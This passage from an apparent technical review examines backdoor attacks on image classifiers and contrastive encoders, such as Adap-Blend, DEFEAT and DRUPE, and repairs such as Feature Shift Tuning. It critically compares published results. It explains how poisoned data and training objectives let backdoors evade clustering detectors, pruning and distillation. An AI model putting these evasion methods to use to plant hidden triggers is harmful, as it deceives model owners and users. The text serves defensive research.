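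Pruning also sharply reduced accuracy for some of Tan and Shokri's ordinary backdoors, so entanglement may not explain that loss. In two of the four combinations of network and dataset, accuracy fell below 40% before the ordinary backdoor disappeared, and they left those two out of the comparison. An attack can also defeat this pruning method when the backdoor and the clean task share no neurons. In a version aimed only at pruning, they reduced the activations of the backdoor's own neurons while preserving the pattern of signals passing through them. This made the difference that the defender measures tiny, so pruning deleted the clean task's neurons first, and attack success rose as it did so.

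Doan and colleagues tested the Wasserstein backdoor by pruning the neurons that clean inputs activate least, and attack success never fell much faster than accuracy. Zhao and colleagues pruned 95% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a model backdoored with DEFEAT, which left attack success above 90% and accuracy at about 60%. Both papers call this a test of fine-pruning but describe only the pruning, so both tests lack the fine-tuning that Liu and colleagues added to deal with shared neurons.

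Among these attacks, DEFEAT has the best evidence of resistance to repair, which comes from a test with clean-data distillation. Zhao and colleagues applied Neural Attention Distillation to models trained on ten ImageNet classes. After 20 rounds, DEFEAT's attack success had fallen from 99.0% to 80.0%, and accuracy from 82.6% to 79.5%. The five other attacks in the comparison ended with attack success between 7% and 36%.

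It is unclear whether the latent penalty explains DEFEAT's resistance to removal. DEFEAT's trigger is a faint noise pattern that the attacker first optimises to push images towards the target class in a clean model. Such a pattern exploits features that the network learned for its normal task, so it would have some effect even on a model that never had a backdoor. There is no reason to expect distillation on clean data to remove that effect. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the pattern fools a clean model or how DEFEAT performs without the penalty, and either figure would help to answer the question.

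DFST, one of the five other attacks, is evidence against the idea that the penalty protects backdoors from removal. It also tries to suppress unusual features inside the network, but distillation cut its success rate from 98.6% to 31.7% while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Plain fine-tuning had also nearly removed it in Xu, Liu and colleagues' comparison.

### Weakening the signal through the data alone

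An attacker who can only contribute training examples can't add a penalty to the loss. TaCT, an earlier attempt to hide a backdoor under this constraint, made the trigger work only on a single source class. Qi and colleagues found that its poisoned examples still formed a visible cluster when the victim trained with standard image augmentation, and two of the four clustering defences they tried removed all of them.

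The attack is based on two proposed explanations for why triggered and clean inputs separate inside the network, that the trigger's signal is too strong and that it is unrelated to the picture's content. To hide the backdoor, the attacker should therefore poison the data in a way that weakens the signal and forces the network to take the picture into account.

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch make triggered inputs resemble clean ones inside the network by adding training images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. A network that relied only on the trigger would misclassify these images, so to fit all the poisoned data it has to use both the trigger and the rest of the image. This also makes the backdoor less reliable, so the attacker trains with weakened and varied forms of the trigger and uses the full version only when attacking the trained network. Suppose the network scores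 an image's true class 3 points above the target class. An ordinary backdoor might make the trigger add 10 points to the target class. With conflicting labels, training might settle on about 3 points for the weakened trigger, and the full trigger, being stronger, would still change the decision. Varying the trigger also spreads the poisoned examples out, so they are less likely to form a tight cluster. Adap-Blend uses a pattern mixed faintly into the whole image, and Adap-Patch uses small patches.

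On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poisoned examples from each of six existing attacks, but only 6.9% of Adap-Blend's and none of Adap-Patch's. Models retrained on the filtered data still had attack success rates of 69.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SCAn also left both attacks largely intact. Removing the conflicting labels from Adap-Blend raised the share of its poisoned examples that SPECTRE found from 6.9% to 67%.

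The disguise made Adap-Blend less effective, with a success rate of 76.5% before any defence, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary Blend attack. The disguise also stopped working well when Qi and colleagues added many more poisoned examples, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway.

The attacks evaded detection less consistently on other data and networks. On German traffic signs, spectral signatures still found 43% of Adap-Blend's poisoned examples and 74% of Adap-Patch's, and on a different network trained on CIFAR-10 it found more than half for both. SPECTRE found none of Adap-Blend's examples on the traffic signs, but it also found none of ordinary Blend's, so its failure there can't be attributed to the new design. Even on the original network, Qi and colleagues still saw a difference between clean and poisoned examples when they used the true labels to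 draw the best possible boundary between them. They say it is an open question whether poisoning alone can make the two groups overlap completely.

They also tested defences that don't depend on clusters, including repair. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse, then unlearning | Neural Attention Distillation |
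|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 89.0 (91.7) | 78.1 (81.1) | 87.5 (91.9) | 4.9 (80.8) |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 (91.6) | 77.5 (76.9) | 72.4 (91.5) | 9.5 (81.2) |
| BadNets | 99.9 (91.5) | 88.9 (80.7) | 1.7 (90.3) | 3.1 (83.1) |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5 (91.5) | 99.5 (80.9) | 2.2 (89.2) | 19.5 (81.3) |

Blend and Adap-Blend are the fairer pair to compare because they use the same trigger pattern. Distillation reduced the attack success rate to 9.5% for Adap-Blend and 4.9% for Blend, but lowered each model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points. This large loss also occurred with Blend, the ordinary backdoor, so it came from how the repair was run and not from overlapping representations. Fine-pruning failed against all four attacks, though it lowered accuracy about four points more for Adap-Blend's model than for Blend's.

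Adap-Patch kept more of its success under distillation than BadNets, 19.5% against 3.1%. But the two attacks use different patches, and Qi and colleagues didn't run the proper control, which would be to repair a model trained with Adap-Patch's patches and ordinary labels.

Adap-Patch shows that an attack can evade clustering defences and still be vulnerable to other kinds. All four clustering defences missed most or all of its poisoned examples on CIFAR-10, but trigger inversion followed by unlearning cut its attack success rate to 2.2% and lowered accuracy by about two points. STRIP, which Qi and colleagues allowed to flag 10% of clean inputs by mistake, caught 99.9% of its triggered inputs. The attacker can use a weaker trigger to avoid STRIP, but the version that STRIP caught only 5% of the time succeeded in just 26% of attacks. Adap-Blend evaded both STRIP and trigger inversion with unlearning.

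### Triggers made of ordinary features

In 2020, Lin, Xu, Liu and Zhang proposed the composite backdoor. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), which introduces the detection method Beatrix, describes the backdoor's trigger as a combination of features that the model already knows, so the attack needs no foreign pattern. In the example tested there, the model classifies a picture that mixes an aeroplane with a car as "bird", but gives aeroplanes alone and cars alone their usual labels.

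This is sharing of features in a very direct sense, and a small example helps to show what follows from it. Let a model have one feature each for birds, aeroplanes and cars, with a value of 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. Suppose that it answers "bird" when

$$2\cdot\text{bird} + \text{aeroplane} + \text{car} - 1.5 > 0.$$

A bird scores 0.5, an aeroplane or a car alone scores −0.5, and an aeroplane with a car scores 0.5, so the backdoor works. Pruning inactive neurons won't remove it, because the clean task uses all three features. But the defender can remove it without losing accuracy on the clean task by setting the weights for aeroplanes and cars to zero. Birds then still score 0.5, and everything else scores below zero.

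Fine-tuning on clean data even pushes the model in that direction. Training on a clean picture of an aeroplane lowers the aeroplane weight in the bird score, because the picture isn't labelled as a bird, and pictures of cars do the same for the car weight. The clean task needs both features, but it doesn't need the backdoor's use of them. Fine-tuning is therefore worth testing on composite backdoors, though it may not always work, because a real network could combine the features in earlier layers, where clean data might have less effect.

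Detection may also be possible, because each feature of the trigger is normal but the combination is rare. Beatrix uses Gram matrices, which record the products of pairs of features and so reflect which features occur together. In the example, the product of the aeroplane and car features is 0 for every clean picture and 1 for every triggered one. When the Beatrix researchers ran Lin and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10, "bird" was the only class with an anomaly score above the threshold. They tested only detection and did not try to repair the model.

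## Low poisoning rates and entanglement that nobody designed

Attackers have made triggered and clean inputs overlap by changing the training objective or by adding trigger images with correct labels. Min and colleagues found that ordinary attacks can produce the same overlap by accident when they poison only a small share of the training data. At these low poisoning rates, two common repairs that worked at high rates largely failed. Min and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, which they designed a new repair to undo. Their repair works well on small networks, but the evidence for their explanation is weaker, and a rival explanation accounts for some of the same results.

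### Repair at different poisoning rates

Min and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with four attacks that need only poisoned data: BadNets, Blended, SSBA and the label-consistent attack. Blended is the Blend attack with a cartoon picture as its pattern. SSBA adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image. The label-consistent attack alters only images already in the target class, so every label stays correct. They tested poisoning rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%. The label-consistent attack can't go above 10% because the target class holds only a tenth of the images.

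Fine-tuning and linear probing repaired models with BadNets, Blended and SSBA backdoors at poisoning rates of 10% and above. Against the label-consistent attack, they worked at rates as low as 5%. Linear probing did slightly better than fine-tuning, with attack success below 5% and a loss of at most 2.5 points of accuracy. At lower poisoning rates, both repairs mostly failed.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about half of the images labelled as the target class are poisoned, while at 1% about one in eleven are. Min and colleagues don't explain why a smaller share of poisoned images should mix more thoroughly with the class's genuine images. Qi and colleagues' idea that networks learn a strong, separate signal for the trigger suggests a possible reason, which is that a network would gain much more from such a signal when fitting 5,000 poisoned images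 than when fitting 500.

The table shows the averages over the four attacks at 1% and 0.5%, in per cent.

| Repair | What it trains | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| Linear probing | last layer | 90.9 | 94.4 |
| Fine-tuning | whole network | 74.4 | 92.6 |
| Fine-tuning after a reset | whole network, with a new random last layer | 52.6 | 93.6 |
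| Extractor-only tuning | extractor, behind a random and frozen last layer | 15.1 | 91.8 |

Linear probing didn't lower attack success in any of the eight tests, and in five it raised it slightly, as in the two-feature example.

In extractor-only tuning, the defender instead replaces the last layer with random weights, freezes them, and trains the extractor until the random layer classifies clean images correctly. Min and colleagues first tried keeping the old last layer, but the extractor then changed too little. Using a random layer removed most of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about three points. They attribute the drop to the random layer never adapting to the task, and their later results support this, because a version that also trains the last layer loses only about one point.

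Some individual results do not fit the averages. Fine-tuning cut SSBA's success from 79.5% to 30.2% at a 1% poisoning rate, although Min and colleagues write that it "completely" fails at low rates. Extractor-only tuning left the label-consistent attack with 65.0% success at 1% but 22.2% at 0.5%, even though fewer poisoned images should have increased entanglement and made repair harder. That difference could be noise; when Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets test at 0.5% ten times on CIFAR-100, attack success after repair varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. Single runs can support the large gap between high and low poisoning rates, but not the ordering of 1% and 0.5%.

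### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues wanted the thorough change that extractor-only tuning brings without its loss of accuracy. Their method, Feature Shift Tuning, trains the extractor's weights θ and the last layer's weights w together, and solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(w^{\top}\varphi_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\alpha\,\langle w,\,w_{\text{old}}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|=\|w_{\text{old}}\|.$$

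The defender saves the last layer's weights, then replaces them with random ones and leaves the feature extractor as it is. For each batch of clean images, she takes a gradient step on the whole network to reduce the classification error plus α times the inner product of the new and old last-layer weights. She then rescales the last layer to its original norm. On CIFAR-10 this takes 10 passes over the clean data, while the other tuning methods in the comparison ran for 100.

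With the length fixed, the inner product equals $\|w_{\text{old}}\|^2\cos\beta$, where β is the angle between the new and old weights, so the penalty depends only on direction. Without the constraint, the defender could set w to $-t\,w_{\text{old}}$ and make the penalty arbitrarily negative by raising t, and the penalty would soon outweigh the classification error.

The penalty contains w but not θ, so it affects the extractor only indirectly. Without the penalty, a reset last layer reduces the error most quickly by drifting back towards its old weights, because the extractor still arranges images to suit them. The penalty discourages this drift, so the extractor has to rearrange the images instead. Min and colleagues would have preferred to push triggered and clean representations apart directly, but a defender has no triggered inputs, so their method uses the old weights as a stand-in.

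This doesn't guarantee the backdoor goes away. Suppose clean negatives sit at (−1, 0), clean positives and triggered inputs both sit at (1, 0), and the last layer changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Every input now scores zero, and the extractor has to learn a useful second feature. If it builds that feature from the objects in the images, triggered inputs will score as negatives, since they still show negative objects. But the extractor could also copy its old first feature into the second, which would classify clean images perfectly and leave the trigger working as before.

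Something similar may have happened with German traffic signs. When Min and colleagues kept tuning after a reset, with the last layer either frozen or free, attack success fell and then rose again. They interpret this as a sign that the model was recovering its backdoor features. Extractor-only tuning, the best of the simple repairs on CIFAR-10, left average attack success at 43.9% on traffic signs, and at 96.1% for the Blended attack with a 5% poisoning rate.

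Feature Shift Tuning did much better. The table gives averages over several attacks at poisoning rates of 5% or less. Swin is a large transformer pretrained on other photographs.

| Data and network | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.8 → 0.5 | 94.1 → 93.1 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 82.1 → 0.4 | 97.4 → 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin | 87.4 → 0.3 | 85.4 → 80.0 |
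| Tiny ImageNet, Swin | 95.4 → 0.2 | 85.2 → 79.7 |

On the two smaller networks, removing the backdoors lowered accuracy by about one point. If the backdoors there were entangled, the entanglement protected them very little. The method also needs few clean images. With only 50 on CIFAR-10, overall attack success still fell below 2%.

The transformers lost more than five points, which Min and colleagues call a slight compromise. Much of that loss probably comes from retraining a large network on 5% of its data. Another group's method, fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, lost four points on Tiny ImageNet and still left 58.5% attack success. The paper doesn't include a repair of a clean transformer, which would show how much of the loss is unrelated to a backdoor.

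The published comparison also exaggerates the lead over I-BAU, one of the older methods. On CIFAR-10, it lists I-BAU's average attack success as 54.46% with a standard deviation of 143, which is impossible for values between 0 and 100. But the nineteen individual results average about 21%.

### Where the method is weaker

Feature Shift Tuning at first failed on VGG-19, an older network design, because the network's classifier has more than one linear layer and changing only the last one didn't remove the backdoor. Min and colleagues extended the penalty to all of these layers, which cut average attack success to 6.2%. The standard deviation was 11.6 points, so some attacks must have succeeded far more often than the average. Xiao and colleagues later found that the method removed an entangled watermark from stolen CIFAR-10 models but left 69% of it on larger photographs.

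Min and colleagues also tried attacks designed to overlap with clean inputs. For Adap-Patch, they raised the number of correctly labelled trigger images from 150 to 450. Attack success after repair rose from 0.3% to 5.4%, and the accuracy lost rose from 1.0 to 3.1 points, even though the backdoor was weaker before repair. This is the paper's best hint that deeper entanglement makes a backdoor harder to remove without losing accuracy, but it comes from three models, and Adap-Blend showed no such steady rise.

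Min and colleagues also built their own version of adversarial embedding, an attack that Tan and Shokri had tested against detectors and pruning but not against fine-tuning. After Feature Shift Tuning, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in all six models. Five of them lost between 1.6 and 2.3 points of accuracy, and the sixth became more accurate. So fine-tuning on clean data can remove a backdoor even when the attacker has trained the model to make the features overlap. This assumes that the rebuilt attack hides its trigger as well as the original did, which Min and colleagues don't measure.

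### Is entanglement the reason?

Part of the evidence for entanglement comes from two plots of a Blended backdoor, at poisoning rates of 10% and 1%, with each image's representation reduced to two dimensions. At 10% the triggered images form their own cluster, and at 1% they lie among the clean members of the target class. As with the watermark plots, the overlap may not hold in the full representation space. A stronger test would train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart there. Qi and colleagues did roughly this for their own attacks and could still see a difference. The lack of such a test is typical of the field. Abad and colleagues found that only 9 of 183 defence papers report any measure of how stealthy an attack is.

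The successful repairs, the other part of the evidence, have a second possible explanation. Resetting the last layer also makes the network's weights move further than they would in ordinary fine-tuning, and that movement alone may remove the backdoor, whether or not it was entangled.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) argue in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that a backdoored model already classifies clean images well, so fine-tuning on them produces tiny gradients and barely changes the weights. When they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate, attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed in size. Gradients were small for all neurons, and no larger for the neurons that respond most to the trigger. The triggered images still formed a cluster in their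 plot after fine-tuning, which is evidence against the idea that separation makes a backdoor easy to remove.

Their remedy changes where the defender measures the gradient. Before each step, she moves the weights a short way in the direction that most increases the error on clean images, and then uses the gradient from that worse position:

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T^{2}\nabla L(w)}{\|T\,\nabla L(w)\|},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\epsilon).$$

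Here w is the set of all the network's weights, ρ limits the size of the move, η is the learning rate, and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. T makes larger weights move further, because Zhu and colleagues found that neurons that respond to the trigger tend to have larger weights. With this method, attack success for the same backdoor fell to 4.9%, and accuracy dropped by one point. Across ten attacks, average attack success was 2.5% after this repair and 38.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

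An even simpler change, penalizing the size of all the weights during fine-tuning, reduced the Blended backdoor's attack success to 7.7% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Neither method resets the last layer or tries to separate triggered from clean inputs.

However, Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked at a 10% poisoning rate and failed at 1%. Small gradients alone don't predict this difference, because models with high and low poisoning rates all fit their clean data well. Small gradients also don't explain why a reset alone left an average attack success rate of 43.9% in the paper's larger CIFAR-10 comparison, when the same reset with the penalty left 0.5%.

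### The same attack with opposite results

Two groups tested the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, with the same cartoon picture as the trigger and closely related networks. Min and colleagues report that fine-tuning and linear probing worked, but Zhu and colleagues report that fine-tuning failed.

The amount of clean data doesn't explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues had more, 5% of the training set against 2%, and in their own tests fine-tuning worked less well with less data. Attack success after fine-tuning was 77.2% with 10% of the training set, 82.2% with 5% and 88.0% with 1%.

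The trigger might matter, since Zhu and colleagues blended the picture in half as strongly. The learning rate might matter too, since Min and colleagues tried three for fine-tuning and Zhu and colleagues used the lowest of these. Higher rates move the weights further, which should help if fine-tuning fails because the weights move too little. For linear probing, Min and colleagues used rates at least ten times higher still, which may partly explain why it worked so well. A separate cluster lets the last layer reject triggered inputs, but clean data contain nothing that would train it to do so.

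The two groups also trained their backdoored models differently. Xu, Xu and Zhu showed in 2026 that changing how the original model is trained can determine whether fine-tuning removes a BadNets backdoor. Neither 2023 paper varies these conditions one at a time, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Zhu and colleagues report identical figures for ordinary fine-tuning at 5% and 1% poisoning for all ten attacks, so one set must be a copying error. Their distillation figures do differ between those two rates. Averaged over the eight attacks that change labels, attack success after distillation was about 28% at a 10% poisoning rate and about 48% at both 5% and 1%. This supports Min and colleagues' finding that repair gets harder below 10%, although it was no harder at 1% than at 5%.

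A better experiment would reset the last layer, freeze the extractor, and retrain only the last layer on clean images. If the features of triggered inputs lie among those of clean target-class images, the new layer will again classify triggered inputs as the target class. If the features lie apart, attack success should fall, because retraining on clean images would not specifically link them to that class. Neither paper reports this test.

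Both accounts may well be right about different steps. Overlap would explain why retraining the last layer can't remove a lightly poisoned backdoor. Fine-tuning the whole network could in principle remove it, but often doesn't change the feature extractor enough, which small gradients would explain.

### Poisoning rates in later evaluations

The field could easily miss defence failures at low poisoning rates because few papers test there. Abad and colleagues' 2025 survey found that defence papers most often test at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, and only about one in twenty goes down to 0.5%. The survey also includes more than 3,000 new experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time.

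On CIFAR-100, attack success after distillation averaged 32.0% at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 33.2% at 1%, but 20.5% at 5% and 25.0% at 20%. This resembles the pattern Min and colleagues reported, on newer and more varied tests, but the higher averages at low rates may be due to Narcissus, one of the five attacks and among the hardest to defend against. Narcissus alters only images from the target class, so on CIFAR-100 it can't poison more than 1% of the data, and the averages at 5% and 20% leave it out.

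Other defences showed the reverse. With training data filtered by spectral signatures, attack success rose from 41.4% at a 0.5% poisoning rate to 95.3% at 20%. Such figures mostly show that more poison makes a stronger backdoor when the defence does little to stop it, so they don't contradict the finding about fine-tuning.

The same experiments show again that lost accuracy is weak evidence of entanglement. I-BAU left CIFAR-100 models with about 40% accuracy regardless of the poisoning rate, including 39.6% when there was no backdoor.

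The survey doesn't test Feature Shift Tuning or Zhu and colleagues' method. It runs each defence with its default settings, because a defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose better ones. Default settings could make Feature Shift Tuning less effective. It worked over a wide range of α on CIFAR-10, but Min and colleagues used a value 200 times smaller for the transformers.

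The survey is also inconsistent about attackers who know the defence. Its introduction states that defences almost never face such attackers, but it counts 58% of the papers as considering them. Min and colleagues' paper would fall in that 58% for its tests on Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and adversarial embedding. However, those attacks predate Feature Shift Tuning and were designed to evade other defences.

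### Finding a lightly poisoned backdoor

A low poisoning rate makes clustering defences less effective even without entanglement. The spectral signatures method relies on extra variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², where ε is the poisoned share of the target class. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, ε is about one half and ε(1 − ε) is 0.25. At a 1% rate, ε(1 − ε) is about 0.08, so the signal is only a third as strong for the same distance ‖Δ‖. Any overlap would also shrink that distance.

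A newer method looks for the backdoor in the last layer and uses what it finds for the repair. For each class k, Iwahana and colleagues compute the shortest shift s that would send the representation of every clean image x_i to that class:

$$\min_{s}\ \tfrac12\|s\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}\big(s+\varphi(x_i)\big)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } j\neq k \text{ and all } i.$$

They flag a class whose shift is unusually short. They then fine-tune the model to classify clean images correctly even with this shift added, as a substitute for training on the unknown trigger. They report suppressing backdoors better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet.

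The approach assumes that a small trigger changes the representation only slightly, but a network can respond to a small sticker with a large change. If the trigger moves an image's representation to the middle of the target class, the last layer doesn't need a shortcut, and the shortest shift for that class may be as long as for any other. A thoroughly entangled backdoor should therefore be a hard case for this method, and low poisoning rates would be a natural setting to test this.

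### Whether repaired models stay clean

A low attack success rate after repair may not last. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports what happened when repaired models were trained a little further, in a way that doesn't give a clean model the backdoor. Their attack success rates started very low but quickly rose again. This happened with every repair method tested and across different datasets, network designs and poisoning rates. The repairs had evidently left something in the weights that made the backdoor easy to relearn. Ngo, Heng and colleagues saw a similar recovery in watermarks, even when they retrained on clean data alone.

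A model that relearns a backdoor quickly is dangerous only if someone trains it further. Owners do update their models, often with new data from the same sources that supplied the poisoned images.

Min and colleagues' results don't rule out this kind of recovery. In their plots, Feature Shift Tuning moves the triggered images away from the clean members of the target class. If the triggered images now form a separate group, the extractor still responds to the trigger, and a small change to the last layer could connect it to the target class again. If the extractor no longer responded to the trigger, each image would have returned to its true class. Attack success can't distinguish these outcomes because it counts only the triggered images that receive the target label, so an image assigned to another wrong class counts as repaired. The share of triggered images that get their correct label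 back would be more informative, but they report only attack success and clean accuracy.

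## Contrastive learning, where the clean objective also teaches the backdoor

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on images without labels, unlike the classifiers discussed so far, which learned from labelled examples. The encoder serves as the feature extractor φ. For each image, the trainer makes two altered versions, called views, for example by random cropping or colour shifts. The encoder learns to give similar representations to views of the same image and dissimilar ones to views of different images. Other people can then train a small classifier on top of the encoder for their own task, using relatively few labelled images.

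SimCLR, a widely used method, minimises the InfoNCE loss. For a view x, it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{x^-}e^{\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x^-)/\tau}},$$

where x⁺ is the other view of the same image, the sum runs over views x⁻ of other images, and τ is a temperature.

An attacker who can only contribute unlabelled images often puts the trigger on pictures of the target class, such as birds. Suppose two views of such a picture have a dot product of 2 because of the bird features they share, the only other image has a dot product of 1 with them, and the temperature τ is 1. The loss is then 0.31. If the encoder adds a feature that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the first dot product rises to 3 and the loss falls to 0.13, just as it would if the encoder had added a feature for beaks.

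If the trigger had its own separate feature, that feature would never be active in the clean images used to train a classifier, so the classifier would not learn to connect it with birds. In supervised learning the label makes this connection, but in contrastive learning the encoder has to make it by placing triggered images where it places birds. Random cropping can cause this when one view shows mainly the trigger and the other mainly the bird, because the loss pulls their representations together. On this reasoning, the backdoor needs some overlap with the target class to work.

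Two defences fit this explanation. *Data Poisoning Based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested localised cropping, which takes both views from nearby parts of the image. This weakened the attacks but also made the encoder less useful, presumably because the clean features depend on varied crops too. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) presents an attack that is hard to find with existing detectors, and reports that breaking up the co-occurrence the attack relies on removes the backdoor.

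The trigger must also survive the changes between views. An encoder that learns to ignore colour shifts will tend to ignore a trigger that resembles one. The attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) therefore includes a term that keeps triggered images distinct from ordinary altered views.

### Supervised and contrastive backdoors compared

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained the same network design with supervised learning and with three contrastive methods (SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo). They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and poisoned 1% of the training images. Their main trigger changed the image's frequency spectrum, and they also tried a small patch. They chose training lengths that gave supervised and contrastive models similar clean accuracy.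 On CIFAR-10, the frequency trigger succeeded 98.3% of the time with SimCLR, 89.1% with MoCo and 61.5% with BYOL.

In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, sometimes reaching zero within the first few passes over the data. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar pace. This may be because a supervised network can fit a poisoned image by recognising the trigger alone, while a contrastive encoder trained with InfoNCE must also tell that image from other poisoned images. In the example above, if the other image also carried the trigger, its dot product would rise to 2 and the loss would return to 0.31.

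Li and colleagues measured overlap with an "entanglement ratio", the share of poisoned images among the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images. They searched for neighbours in a pool with equal numbers of images from every class, plus the same number of poisoned ones. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, the ratio was about 31%, similar to the share of clean target-class images. In supervised models, poisoned images were about as rare among the neighbours as images from an unrelated class.

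The CIFAR-100 figure is hard to interpret. The stated procedure samples 800 images per class and 1,000 more from the target class, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 per class. Poisoning 1% of a dataset with 100 equal classes would also put the trigger on every training image of the target class. CIFAR-10 has neither problem and shows the same difference between supervised and contrastive models.

Triggered images can form a tight cluster in the middle of the target class even when the ratio is high, and Li and colleagues found something like this with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. They compared the average distance between images within each group, on a scale where the smallest average was 0. Triggered images scored 0.0, and every clean class scored at least 0.56.

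Varying the trigger's strength gives the best evidence that the attack depends on overlap. As the trigger got stronger, attack success in supervised models rose to about 100% and stayed there. In contrastive models it rose and then fell sharply, and the entanglement ratio followed a similar curve. With SimCLR and a patch trigger, enlarging the patch raised success to 57.0% and then lowered it to 0.1%. A very strong trigger links the poisoned images to each other but overwhelms the content that links them to the target class.

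### Supervised defences on contrastive encoders

The table shows how three defences performed on CIFAR-10. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags training images whose loss falls unusually fast. SCAn looks for classes whose representations seem to mix two groups.

| Defence and trigger | What the figure measures | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, frequency | poisoned images found when it flags 1% of the data | 92.8% | 2.4% |
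| SCAn, frequency | poisoned images found at 2% false alarms | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| SCAn, patch | the same | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Neural Cleanse, frequency | anomaly index (alarm above 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Neural Cleanse, patch | the same | 4.57 | 1.09 |

The loss still carried some information about contrastive poison. When Anti-Backdoor Learning flagged 5% of the data, it found 39.6% of the poisoned images, while a random selection would find 5%. Li and colleagues attribute the higher share mainly to the low poisoning rate, but a low rate wouldn't increase the share that a random selection finds.

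Activation clustering failed even though Li and colleagues assumed that the defender had labels. The target class looked less like two clusters than some clean classes did. Since missing labels can't explain this, the likelier cause is overlap between backdoor and clean features.

This explanation is weaker for Neural Cleanse, which also missed the frequency trigger in the supervised model. For the patch trigger, the supervised and contrastive results differ sharply, but Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the trigger type and heavy image augmentation. In their test of STRIP on the contrastive frequency backdoor, it caught 1.1% of triggered images at a 1% false-alarm rate, no better than chance.

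Pruning about 240 of the least active neurons removed the supervised backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive models, attack success and accuracy fell together until almost no neurons were left. As in several earlier papers, the test is called fine-pruning, but its description includes no fine-tuning.

The paper's fine-tuning test trained only the new classifier and left the encoder unchanged. The trigger still lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 35.2 points when the encoder had been trained with SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-100 images. The drop was 32.4 points with a supervised encoder, so contrastive training made little difference in this case. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) describes how a defender can repair the encoder itself before training any classifier on it.

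### Filtering and pruning without labels

Li and colleagues based a defence on the tight clump. They clustered all the training images by representation, discarded the densest clusters and retrained. With one setting, this removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 13.3%, and accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. A more selective setting removed only 0.4% of the clean images but missed a fifth of the poisoned ones, which left attack success at 43.8%.

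They also tried CLP, a pruning method that had failed against the entangled watermark. CLP uses no data and deletes channels whose weights could make them unusually sensitive to small input changes. It reduced attack success to 14.3%, with 80.4% accuracy. The range of thresholds that worked was only about a sixth as wide as for the supervised backdoor, so a defender could more easily miss it.

Both methods therefore removed most of an entangled backdoor while lowering accuracy by about two points. The clean task evidently did not need most of what made the trigger work.

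### An attack on encoders that avoids forming a clump

Self-supervised learning doesn't entangle every backdoor with clean features. In BadEncoder, a 2022 attack, an attacker who controls training starts from a clean encoder and trains it to give triggered images nearly the same representation as a few reference pictures of the target class. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the representations of BadEncoder's triggered images lay far outside the clean distribution, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to each other.

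Their own attack, DRUPE, suppresses both signs. One part of its objective reduces the Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean representations, as some attacks on supervised models do, but divides that distance by the spread of the clean representations. Without the division, the encoder could halve the distance by halving every representation, which would leave the two groups just as easy to separate. Another part spreads the representations of triggered images around those of the reference images so they don't collapse onto one point.

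Tao and colleagues tested two detectors on encoders trained on CIFAR-10. Beatrix checks individual inputs for unusual representations. DECREE searches for a small patch that gives many images similar representations. In the table, 50% accuracy is chance level, and the distance is relative to the spread of clean representations.

| Attack | Distance from clean images | Similarity among triggered images | Beatrix accuracy | DECREE accuracy |
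|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 12.95 | 0.99 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Wasserstein backdoor | 1.98 | 0.97 | 53.2% | 100% |
| Adversarial embedding | 2.67 | 0.98 | 47.4% | 100% |
| DRUPE | 0.92 | 0.34 | 51.7% | 50% |

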